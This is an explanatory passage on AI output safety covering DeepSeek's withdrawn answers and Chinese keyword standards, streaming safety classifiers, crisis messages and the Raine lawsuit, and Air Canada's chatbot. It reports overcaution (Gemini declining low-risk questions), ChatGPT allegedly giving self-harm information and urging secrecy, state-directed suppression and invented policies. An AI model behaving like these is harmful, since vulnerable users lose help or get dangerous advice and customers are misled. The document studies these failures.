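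An app that covers a known set of companies can avoid invented links by not letting the model write addresses. As with the player cards in the snooker app, the model would choose a company from a list, and the app would insert the login address from its own records. A bank's assistant needs only one address. A general chatbot would need a record for every company that people ask about, and the records would be most useful for smaller companies. Netcraft found that models got login addresses wrong more often for credit unions and regional banks than for global brands, probably because the smaller institutions appear less often in the text that models learn from. Registering every address a model might invent wouldn't work, because the possible variations are unlimited.

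## DeepSeek's withdrawn answers and China's keyword rules

In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw answers on political subjects disappear and a stock message take their place. The app streamed its answers, and a filter removed some of them after people had begun to read. Any app that streams must either delay text until a check has finished or show text that it may later remove. Chinese standards specify how large a company's keyword list should be and how often its model should refuse, but they leave this choice to the company.

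### What users saw

Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, described DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen Square just after it became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. When asked about the square's historical significance, the app began to write about the 1989 massacre, then deleted the text and showed the message "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When asked about the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, it wrote several paragraphs on human rights violations before replacing them with the same message.

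PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) describes a test with a less direct question, about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The app had correctly named and dated the photograph when the refusal message appeared. ChatGPT had also stopped partway through answers when it reached a blocked name, but DeepSeek stopped mid-sentence and removed what it had already shown.

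The filter didn't always trigger. NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* reports that the app sometimes withdrew its answer to a question and at other times answered the same question immediately. The model may have worded its answer differently, as with the song app on Apple's servers.

### The app's filter and the model's training

A language model can stop writing or change the subject, but it can't delete text that is already on the screen, so separate software must have removed the answers. That software wasn't the only restriction. DeepSeek published R1, the model behind these answers, for anyone to download, and a downloaded copy runs without the company's app or servers. If the copy still refuses a question, the refusal comes from its training.

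Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for such refusals in *R1dacted*. They compiled 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then collected questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, so that a request for help with hacking, for example, wouldn't count as political. R1 avoided a normal answer to about 10,030 of the remaining questions. In 97.3% of these cases it gave a stock statement of the Chinese government's position, and in 2.7% it refused outright. Either way, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes first.

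Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts that had this effect, so their figures don't show how often R1 avoids political questions in general.

Training can also make a model leave things out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on the 99 topics that had the most censored articles. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the prompt's keywords than the answer did. An omission like this is harder to notice than a withdrawn answer, because the user sees a complete reply and no error.

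Meyer tried a small version of R1 on a laptop, and it answered the questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It also described China's president, Xi Jinping, but declined to answer when asked whether he had done anything bad, although it answered the same question about Donald Trump. Running R1 on the laptop removed the app's filter but also changed the model, since DeepSeek had made the small versions by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1.

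There is less evidence about the paid programming interface, which lets developers use the model on the company's servers without the app. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, cites Naseh and colleagues on "important differences" between using such an interface and running a local copy. It also notes that Chinese companies restrict answers both in training and by filtering at the interface, so developers who avoid the app may still get filtered answers.

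| Version | What testers saw | What could restrict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| App and website | Answers appeared, then vanished | App filter, server filter, training |
| Paid programming interface | Behavior that differed from local copies | Server filter, training |
| Full R1, downloaded | Set-piece answers and refusals | Training |
| Small version on a laptop | Mostly normal answers, one refusal | Training of a different model |

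All the tests of R1 date from the first half of 2025, and DeepSeek may have changed its filter since.

### Hold, check in chunks, or withdraw

Most safety classifiers check finished text. An app that streams answers can hold the whole answer until the classifier has checked it, or show the answer immediately and withdraw it if it fails the check. A compromise is to check the answer in chunks and release each chunk when it passes.

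If an app shows text immediately, the amount that a user can see before removal depends on the speed of the model and of the check:

```text
tokens shown before removal = tokens per second × seconds per check
                            = 50 × 2
                            = 100
```

A hundred tokens is about 75 English words. The table compares the three methods for a 600-token answer, assuming that each check takes two seconds regardless of length and that the model keeps writing during each check.

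| Method | Wait for the first text | Time until the answer is complete | Harmful text shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 14 seconds | 14 seconds | None |
| Check chunks of 100 tokens | 4 seconds | 14 seconds | None |
| Show and withdraw | Almost none | 12 seconds | Up to 100 tokens |

The last figure applies only if the app starts checking a harmful passage as soon as it appears. If the app waits for the end of the answer, all 600 tokens will be on the screen before the check starts. DeepSeek's answer about the photograph vanished in mid-sentence, so its filter was evidently running while the model was still writing.

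Few people could read 75 words in two seconds, so users often read less of an answer than the app displays before withdrawing it. But a screenshot captures all the displayed text, and DeepSeek's users shared many examples on social media. Withdrawing an answer is also too late to stop an image address in it from leaking data.

Checking in chunks has a different weakness, because a chunk may end before its meaning is clear. If the model is writing "Vaccines cause autism, according to a paper that the journal later retracted," a check that sees only the first three words will block an accurate sentence. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that puts the boundaries at the ends of sentences, which would solve this case but not one where the correction came in the next sentence.

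A chunked answer can also fail near the end, after the user has read most of it. The missing part could be the safety warning, as when a streamed recipe hits its token cap.

### Microsoft's asynchronous filter

Developers who use OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can choose between two of these methods. By default, Azure collects the answer in chunks and releases only those that pass its filter. With the Asynchronous Filter, it sends each token immediately and runs the filter at the same time. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described this option in 2024 as a preview for customers with special approval. It is now generally available, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*.

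Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is more than three times the length of a card in the recipe app, and about five seconds of output at four characters per token and 50 tokens per second.

In a sample from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The model begins to write them, and the text passes the checks for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A separate check for copyrighted material then stops the answer, but Azure has already sent the entire 991-character flagged passage.

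Azure stops the stream at that point, but it doesn't control the app's screen, so the developer has to write the code that removes the lyrics already shown. Azure also charges for the tokens the model wrote before the filter stopped it.

Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster option for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing. For consumer apps, the default seems better in most cases. The usual objection is the delay it adds, which shrinks as checks get faster.

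### Classifiers for unfinished text

An ordinary classifier doesn't work very well on a streamed answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that such a classifier is trained on complete answers, so it tends to recognize harm only when the answer is nearly complete. It also has to reread the whole text at every step.

Li and colleagues instead trained a classifier on about 29,000 answers with a label for every word. Labelling each word by hand would have been very slow, so a language model marked the harmful sentences, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. The classifier counts harmful tokens as they arrive and stops the answer when the count reaches a limit that the developer sets. A lower limit catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones.

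After seeing an average of 18% of the tokens, their classifier reached an F1 score above 0.95, about as good as classifiers that read the whole answer. The harmful answers in their data average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. This classifier checks text as fast as the model writes it, but still lets through as much as the two-second check in the earlier example. A faster check solves only part of the problem, because the classifier still needs some text to judge.

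In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this by training a classifier, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. To make the training data, they cut answers off at many points and had four language models continue each fragment four times. A safety classifier scored the 16 continuations from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and they used the average as the fragment's risk. Once trained, StreamGuard estimates this risk from the unfinished text without writing any continuations.

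Kavumba and colleagues tested it on 813 harmful answers. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the sentence that people or software had labeled harmful. The last column of the table shows how often each classifier flagged harmless answers chosen to resemble harmful ones.

| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, trained on average risk | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
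| StreamGuard, trained on the worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, which labels each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial. It looks for the point where an answer becomes harmful instead of predicting that it will. StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers without flagging more harmless ones. When trained on the worst continuation, StreamGuard caught still more harmful answers, but its false positives rose by half.

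Even when an answer is stopped on time, the user may already have read most of a harmful sentence. In 91% of the test answers, the harmful sentence was the first one, so the results provide little evidence about answers that only become harmful later.

The classifiers took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds, so an app could hold each token until its check finished without the user noticing. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works this way, with only 16 million trainable parameters. *PGuard* (2026) can reduce computation by scoring the text once every few tokens, or by sending only flagged text to a slower, more thorough model. Both systems use the main model's internal activity, which developers who rent a model normally can't see. StreamGuard reads only text, so it would suit more apps.

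Unfinished text is still harder to judge than finished text. *FreoStream* (2026) lists two common faults of streaming classifiers: they block sensitive but harmless content, and they get worse when someone deliberately tries to get around them. Anthropic measured the second problem in its own system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Researchers cut off each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it and checked the text before that point. In 1.17% of the attempted attacks, that text was already harmful.

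### China's keyword lists and pass marks

None of these classifiers was built to find answers about Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek hasn't explained how its filter chooses which answers to remove, but Chinese standards describe the kind of keyword list companies are expected to keep.

The technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, was in force in January 2025. Under it, companies are to assess their services against its requirements and submit the results when they register with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek is among the organizations that drafted it.

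Both documents call for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The list must cover 17 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the country's image, promoting terrorism or spreading false and harmful information. Each of these needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so a company decides how to divide the remaining 7,500 or more keywords among the risks.

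TC260 presents the numbers as recommendations, which don't affect a company's overall result, and they appear in an appendix to the 2025 standard "for reference". The pass marks in the 2024 document are firmer.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Answers free of all 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% |

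The 31 risks include the 17 above, along with commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The 2025 standard keeps all three pass marks.

The second test is meant to stop companies from refusing everything that sounds political. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". But the company writes the questions, and the 2024 document lets it run the test itself. A company could therefore pass by using easy questions, such as ones about the Great Wall, even if its app refuses every hard question about 1989.

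A 5% limit also permits many wrong refusals. Suppose a model should refuse 100 of 10,000 questions. If it exactly met both pass marks, it would refuse 95 of those and 495 of the other 9,900, so about five in six refusals would be wrong by the standard's own definition. Blocklists and classifiers elsewhere have the same problem when harm is rare.

Companies are to use keywords to filter training data, check what users type and grade samples of the model's answers. Under the 2024 document, three forbidden inputs in a row, or five in a day, should lead to measures such as suspension. The 2025 standard lets the company set the limit but requires it to tell users. Neither document requires companies to delete an answer after displaying it. The closest rule, new in 2025, covers models that run on a phone or computer. The company must review their output with tools such as keyword lists and update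 the lists whenever the device is online.

The practical effect of the 2025 standard is uncertain. CSET, the Georgetown University center that translated both documents, doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

### The stated aims and the objection

In its introduction to the 2025 standard, the Standardization Administration of China says that generative AI is useful in daily life but causes many new cybersecurity problems, so it urgently needs basic safety requirements. The agency is mainly concerned with services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. TC260 also mentions dangers that worry governments elsewhere, including malware, biological weapons and AI that deceives people or copies itself.

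Critics object that the same filters remove accurate answers. In *Seatbelts and straitjackets*, von Csefalvay argues that a filter that protects people from a recipe for mustard gas can also keep them from factual history, and that "safety" then means the safety of the state. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* adds that the restrictions suppress dissenting views for users abroad as well. The 2024 document covered only services offered to the public within China, so it gave DeepSeek no obvious reason to withdraw answers from an American reader. The 2025 definition drops the reference to China.

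Meyer notes that Chinese companies aren't alone in restricting answers. Naseh and colleagues distinguish restrictions shared by models from many countries, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon, from those found in one company's models and tied to its own policies or its government's. The Tiananmen answers belong to the second group, since the American models in their study discussed such subjects.

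The text of the rules supports the critics' main point. Only one of the eight risks under "socialist core values" mentions falsehood, so a true account of soldiers killing protesters could count as harming the country's image. Both documents also instruct companies to make answers more accurate, but don't cover cases where accuracy and the country's image conflict.

This makes it hard to call the withdrawn answers errors in the usual sense. The removal was a false positive for a user who wanted to know about the photograph, but for a company that had listed the subject as forbidden, the filter worked as intended, only a few seconds late. A better streaming classifier would fix the delay, and users would then never see the accurate text.

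## Crisis messages in chatbots and companion apps

A crisis message is a fallback message that tells someone who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm where to get help. In the US it might read "You don't have to go through this alone. You can call or text 988 at any time." Writing the message is easier than deciding when to show it and whether to answer the user as well. In a 2025 study, three chatbots reliably refused the most dangerous questions when researchers asked each question separately, but they handled less extreme questions inconsistently. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, is largely about such conversations, and the court hasn't yet decided the case.

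### What triggers the message

To detect that a user may be in crisis, an app can look for listed words, run a trained classifier or rely on the model's own judgement. An app that looks for the word "suicide" would show the helpline number to someone who asks who directed the film *Suicide Squad*, and would miss someone who writes "I don't want to wake up tomorrow." A classifier can get both right, but the developer has to choose how high a score triggers the helpline message.

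A crisis check usually covers the user's messages as well as the model's answers. The app can therefore check a message before the model starts to reply, instead of removing an answer already on the screen as DeepSeek's app did.

The model itself can consider the whole conversation, but it may rate a reply too highly. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) used a standard test for counselors to have three models rate possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review, reports the models' scores. Lower scores mean closer agreement with experts.

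| Model | Score | Comparable group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 | Better than trained mental health professionals |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 | Counselors with a master's degree |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | School staff without training |

*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* found that all three models rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did. A model that checked its own drafts this leniently would let through some replies that an expert would reject.

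One safety check can also silently disable another, as when Apple's filter keeps the one sec app from showing its crisis banner.

### Replacing the answer, adding to it or ending the chat

When the crisis message is triggered, the app can show it instead of the answer, show it with the answer, or show it and end the chat. The table compares how these options affect three invented users.

| User | Message replaces the answer | Message added to the answer | Chat ends |
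|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for information that could help them harm themselves | Gets the number only | Gets the number and the dangerous information | Gets the number only, with no one to reply to |
| Says they feel suicidal and wants to talk | Gets the number but no reply | Gets the number and a reply | Loses the conversation |
| Asks about the film | Gets no answer | Gets the answer and an odd message | Loses the conversation |

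None of the three responses suits all three users. The app has to decide both whether to withhold the answer and whether to offer help. The first user needs the answer withheld and an offer of help, the second needs an offer of help and a careful reply, and the third just needs the answer. An app with a single trigger and a single response can't treat these users differently.

The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the law firm representing Adam Raine's parents, quotes OpenAI guidelines, in effect from July 2022 to May 2024, that required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a line such as "I can't answer that." According to the complaint, OpenAI instructed the model in May 2024 to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content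 and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep people chatting. OpenAI may also have made them because a flat refusal is a poor reply to someone who has just said they feel suicidal. The lawyers acknowledge that OpenAI's instructions still required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm and to provide crisis resources. Their stronger objection is that OpenAI also gave ChatGPT conflicting instructions to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant, which makes it harder to recognize a request it should refuse.

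### A test of three chatbots

Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND, led a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, published in the journal *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes it as the most rigorous evidence of its kind so far.

McBain's team wrote 30 questions, ranging from requests for general statistics to ones for information that could directly help someone harm themselves. Thirteen psychologists and psychiatrists rated each question from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk). The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, which gave 9,000 answers.

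| Risk of the question | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Always answered | Always answered | Often declined |
| High | Answered at least one question every time | Answered some | Mostly declined |
| Very high | Always declined | Always declined | Always declined |

All three chatbots refused the six riskiest questions, and McBain was "relatively pleasantly surprised", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*. They usually suggested a professional, a friend or a helpline instead. The result is reassuring but can't rule out occasional failures. A chatbot that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of handling the same question 100 times without a mistake.

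The results for high-risk questions are more worrying. In the Harvard Gazette interview *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), McBain described one such question that ChatGPT answered all 100 times it was asked. Gemini was too cautious and generally declined even low-risk questions, so a student looking up national suicide rates might have got no answer.

According to Psychiatric News (2025), the clinicians rated the risk that someone would use the answer to enable suicide, compared with other purposes, rather than how much danger the user was in. A person who said they had suicidal thoughts and asked for advice therefore posed only a medium-risk question, because good advice is unlikely to cause harm. That person may be in more danger than a novelist who asks a high-risk question. This makes the ratings a good guide to when a chatbot should withhold information,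 but not to when it should offer help.

The team also ran the tests well before the study was published. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that they took place in October 2024, on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three companies have since replaced these models. The researchers also used the models through cloud services for developers. The consumer apps may have had extra checks, just as the ChatGPT app blocked names that OpenAI's programming interface did not.

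Other studies in the review point to the same weakness in the middle of the scale. One compared chatbots with mental health staff who assess military veterans. As a group, the chatbots rated the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high, and GPT-4o recommended a hospital stay for every veteran. An app that showed crisis messages as readily as GPT-4o recommended hospital stays would show one to nearly everyone who sounded unhappy.

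### Risk that builds up over a conversation

McBain's team asked each question on its own. Fortune (2025) notes that the researchers didn't test the back-and-forth conversations common among young people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that GPT-4o was less reliable on self-harm prompts in longer conversations. The Raine complaint cites the company's August 2025 report on GPT-5, which included scores for the older GPT-4o. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single harmful prompts and 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have used harder questions, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole difference.

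The same complaint quotes a post that OpenAI published on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued. The company acknowledged in the post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its rules.

A separate classifier that reads one message at a time wouldn't have this problem, because the earlier conversation can't influence it. But for the same reason, it can't notice a pattern. Suppose a classifier scores each message from 0 to 1 and the app shows a crisis message at 0.5. The app could also keep a running total that gives older messages less weight:

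```text
running total = 0.9 × previous total + score of the newest message
```

Here is an invented conversation with invented scores.

| User's message | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| I failed the exam again. | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| I haven't slept properly in weeks. | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| My family would manage fine without me. | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| I gave my guitar to my brother. | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Thanks for listening all this time. Goodbye. | 0.15 | 0.58 |

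No single message scores near 0.5, and a blocklist of words such as "suicide" would match none of them. The running total passes 0.5 at the fifth message, when the app can still respond.

The running total also causes false positives. If a student discusses a tragic play and every message scores 0.06, the total climbs toward 0.6 and passes 0.5 at the 18th message. Raising the limit would avoid this but miss the conversation in the table. A classifier that reads the last 20 or 30 messages together would probably do better than either method, because those messages could show that the student is writing about a play, but it would take more computation.

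Companion apps, in which a person talks with the same artificial character for weeks or months, make the problem harder. If the total resets with each new chat, the check doesn't count anything a user wrote on previous nights, even if the app has saved their name and worries. Keeping the total between chats would fix this, but the company would then hold a long-term record of its users' mental health, which many of them would not want.

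### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork the previous September. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide and urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family.

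Much of their case is about what OpenAI's software detected. According to Edelson PC, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 scored above 90%. Acting only on scores above 90% would have meant skipping 354 of the 377 messages, but OpenAI would still have had 23 chances to step in.

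The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have analyzed whole conversations and sent messages to human reviewers. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to provide the full text of a copyrighted book. They also allege that a photograph Adam uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of related messages. If that is accurate, the check judged the photograph without its context.

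According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the family's allegations, ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

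OpenAI also blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms require teenagers to have a parent's consent and prohibit using the service for self-harm. Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, adds that the company invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act. Whatever its legal merit, the misuse argument seems weak on safety grounds, because companies write crisis messages for people at risk of suicide.

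In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public couldn't read them. By December 17, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Both accounts of the helpline messages can be true, since ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help more than 100 times and still have continued every conversation. The other content of its answers matters more, because a helpline number does little to offset harmful advice in the same conversation. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave a lot of such advice.

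### What the court has decided

The court's reported decisions so far are about procedure. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI before a single judge and paused them until the court assigned that judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The order groups Raine with cases from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles counties (Superior Court of California, 2026).

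The number of cases has grown since then. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) reports that lawyers at a July hearing expected about two dozen lawsuits to grow to 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 lawsuits before him by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

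OpenAI and the families suing it are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be strictly liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, but OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, to which that rule wouldn't apply. If the families win this argument, they could try to show that a chatbot that keeps talking to a suicidal teenager is defectively designed. The Raines have also sued for negligence, which would require them to show that OpenAI was careless.

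One of the newer lawsuits against OpenAI concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports his father's account of the chats. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. The chats took place months after OpenAI announced new protections, so the case may test whether those changes were enough.

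Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against the company on October 14, after Florida did so in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents, so they have less need than the Raines to prove what caused a particular death.

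### Messages that come too often or too abruptly

OpenAI presents its count of more than 100 referrals as evidence that ChatGPT tried to help. The count could also be a sign that the referrals had stopped working. Adam allegedly first told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in December 2024. If the referrals were spread evenly from then until his death, he would have received more than five a week. A person who sees much the same advice that often may stop reading it. OpenAI has the same concern about frequent link warnings.

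A fixed message that repeats the advice to talk to someone you trust is especially unhelpful to someone who has already tried it. According to OpenAI's filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. A better reply would acknowledge that the earlier attempts failed, suggest another specific person or service, and offer to help with what to say.

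False alarms also make people take crisis messages less seriously. In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If it wrongly showed a crisis message to one in 10,000 of them each week, more than 90,000 people a week would learn that the message can appear for no good reason.

An abrupt crisis message can fail even the first time a user sees it. Ateev Mehrotra, one of McBain's co-authors, told the Associated Press that chatbots mostly respond to suicidal thoughts by putting the problem "right back on the person", with a curt instruction to call a hotline. Mehrotra compared this with the responsibility society gives clinicians, who can temporarily restrict a patient's liberty to help them. A chatbot can't do that, but developers can word its message so that it doesn't seem like an attempt to end the conversation.

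The helpline number also has to work where the user lives. An American number would have been little use to a teenager in Lebanon.

### What OpenAI has changed

After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can limit how their teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if it detects signs of distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify.

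An alert to a parent can work better than a crisis message because it reaches someone who isn't in crisis and can act. But both depend on detecting the risk, so a check that misses a gradual decline will trigger neither. An unnecessary helpline number is a small annoyance, but a false alert could frighten a parent and make a teenager less willing to confide in anyone. An alert therefore needs stronger evidence than a crisis message, which an app can show at a lower risk score.

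OpenAI also said in February that it had developed tests simulating long conversations about mental health. These tests address the weakness in its earlier single-prompt tests more directly than the alerts do. The most useful result for OpenAI to publish would be how often ChatGPT still responds well at the 200th message, compared with the first.

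## Air Canada's chatbot and answers that are well formed but false

In November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that they could fly first and apply for a bereavement discount later. This was false, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The answer would have passed checks on format, length, banned words and links. An app can stop answers like this by comparing each claim with a source, or by showing approved text instead of letting the model write its own.

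### What the chatbot told Moffatt

The main record of the case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

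In the same answer, the words "bereavement fares" linked to Air Canada's page about bereavement travel. According to that page, the policy didn't cover requests made after a trip was over, so the page contradicted the answer.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt paid full price for both flights and applied for the discount on November 17, well within the 90 days. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

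The decision doesn't identify the technology behind the chatbot, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may have displayed a reply an employee had written in advance.

### The airline's defense and the award

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up the argument as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

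Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care and had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada objected that the correct information was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but didn't give the tribunal a copy.

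The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were less than the $880 Moffatt had asked for because the reduced fares would also have carried taxes and charges.

The decision carries limited legal weight, though the case is famous. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. In a message to a mailing list of legal academics (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), Hedley called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem "rather superficially". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on companies' liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

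### Later rulings on liability

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich went further and granted a temporary injunction against Google over an AI Overview, the generated answer shown above Google's search links. The overview had falsely connected publishers with subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that a search engine in Germany is normally liable for the content of other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because the overview contained claims that appeared nowhere in the pages it cited.

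Google argued that users were responsible for checking the facts, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. The Munich court rejected this, much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's version of the argument. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under different laws, and the Hamburg case concerned something a chatbot had made up. Google has said it will appeal the Munich ruling, according to Security Management, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

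A company might have a better defense if the chatbot's promise was hard to believe. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on the website of a Syracuse University law journal, discusses an unconfirmed Reddit account from February 2026 in which a shop's chat assistant invented an 80% discount and the customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The post argues that a business should stand behind whatever its chatbot says. But Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance, which is easier for a 90-day refund period than for an 80% discount. The discount is also easier for an app to catch, because the developer can set a maximum for that field. A maximum wouldn't catch the 90-day period, because many real refund periods are that long.

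### The false answer and the four checks

Suppose an invented airline's app asks a language model for the same information as JSON and gets this:

```json
{
  "answer": "You can apply for the bereavement fare after your trip.",
  "days_to_apply": 90,
  "link": "https://airline.example/bereavement"
}
```

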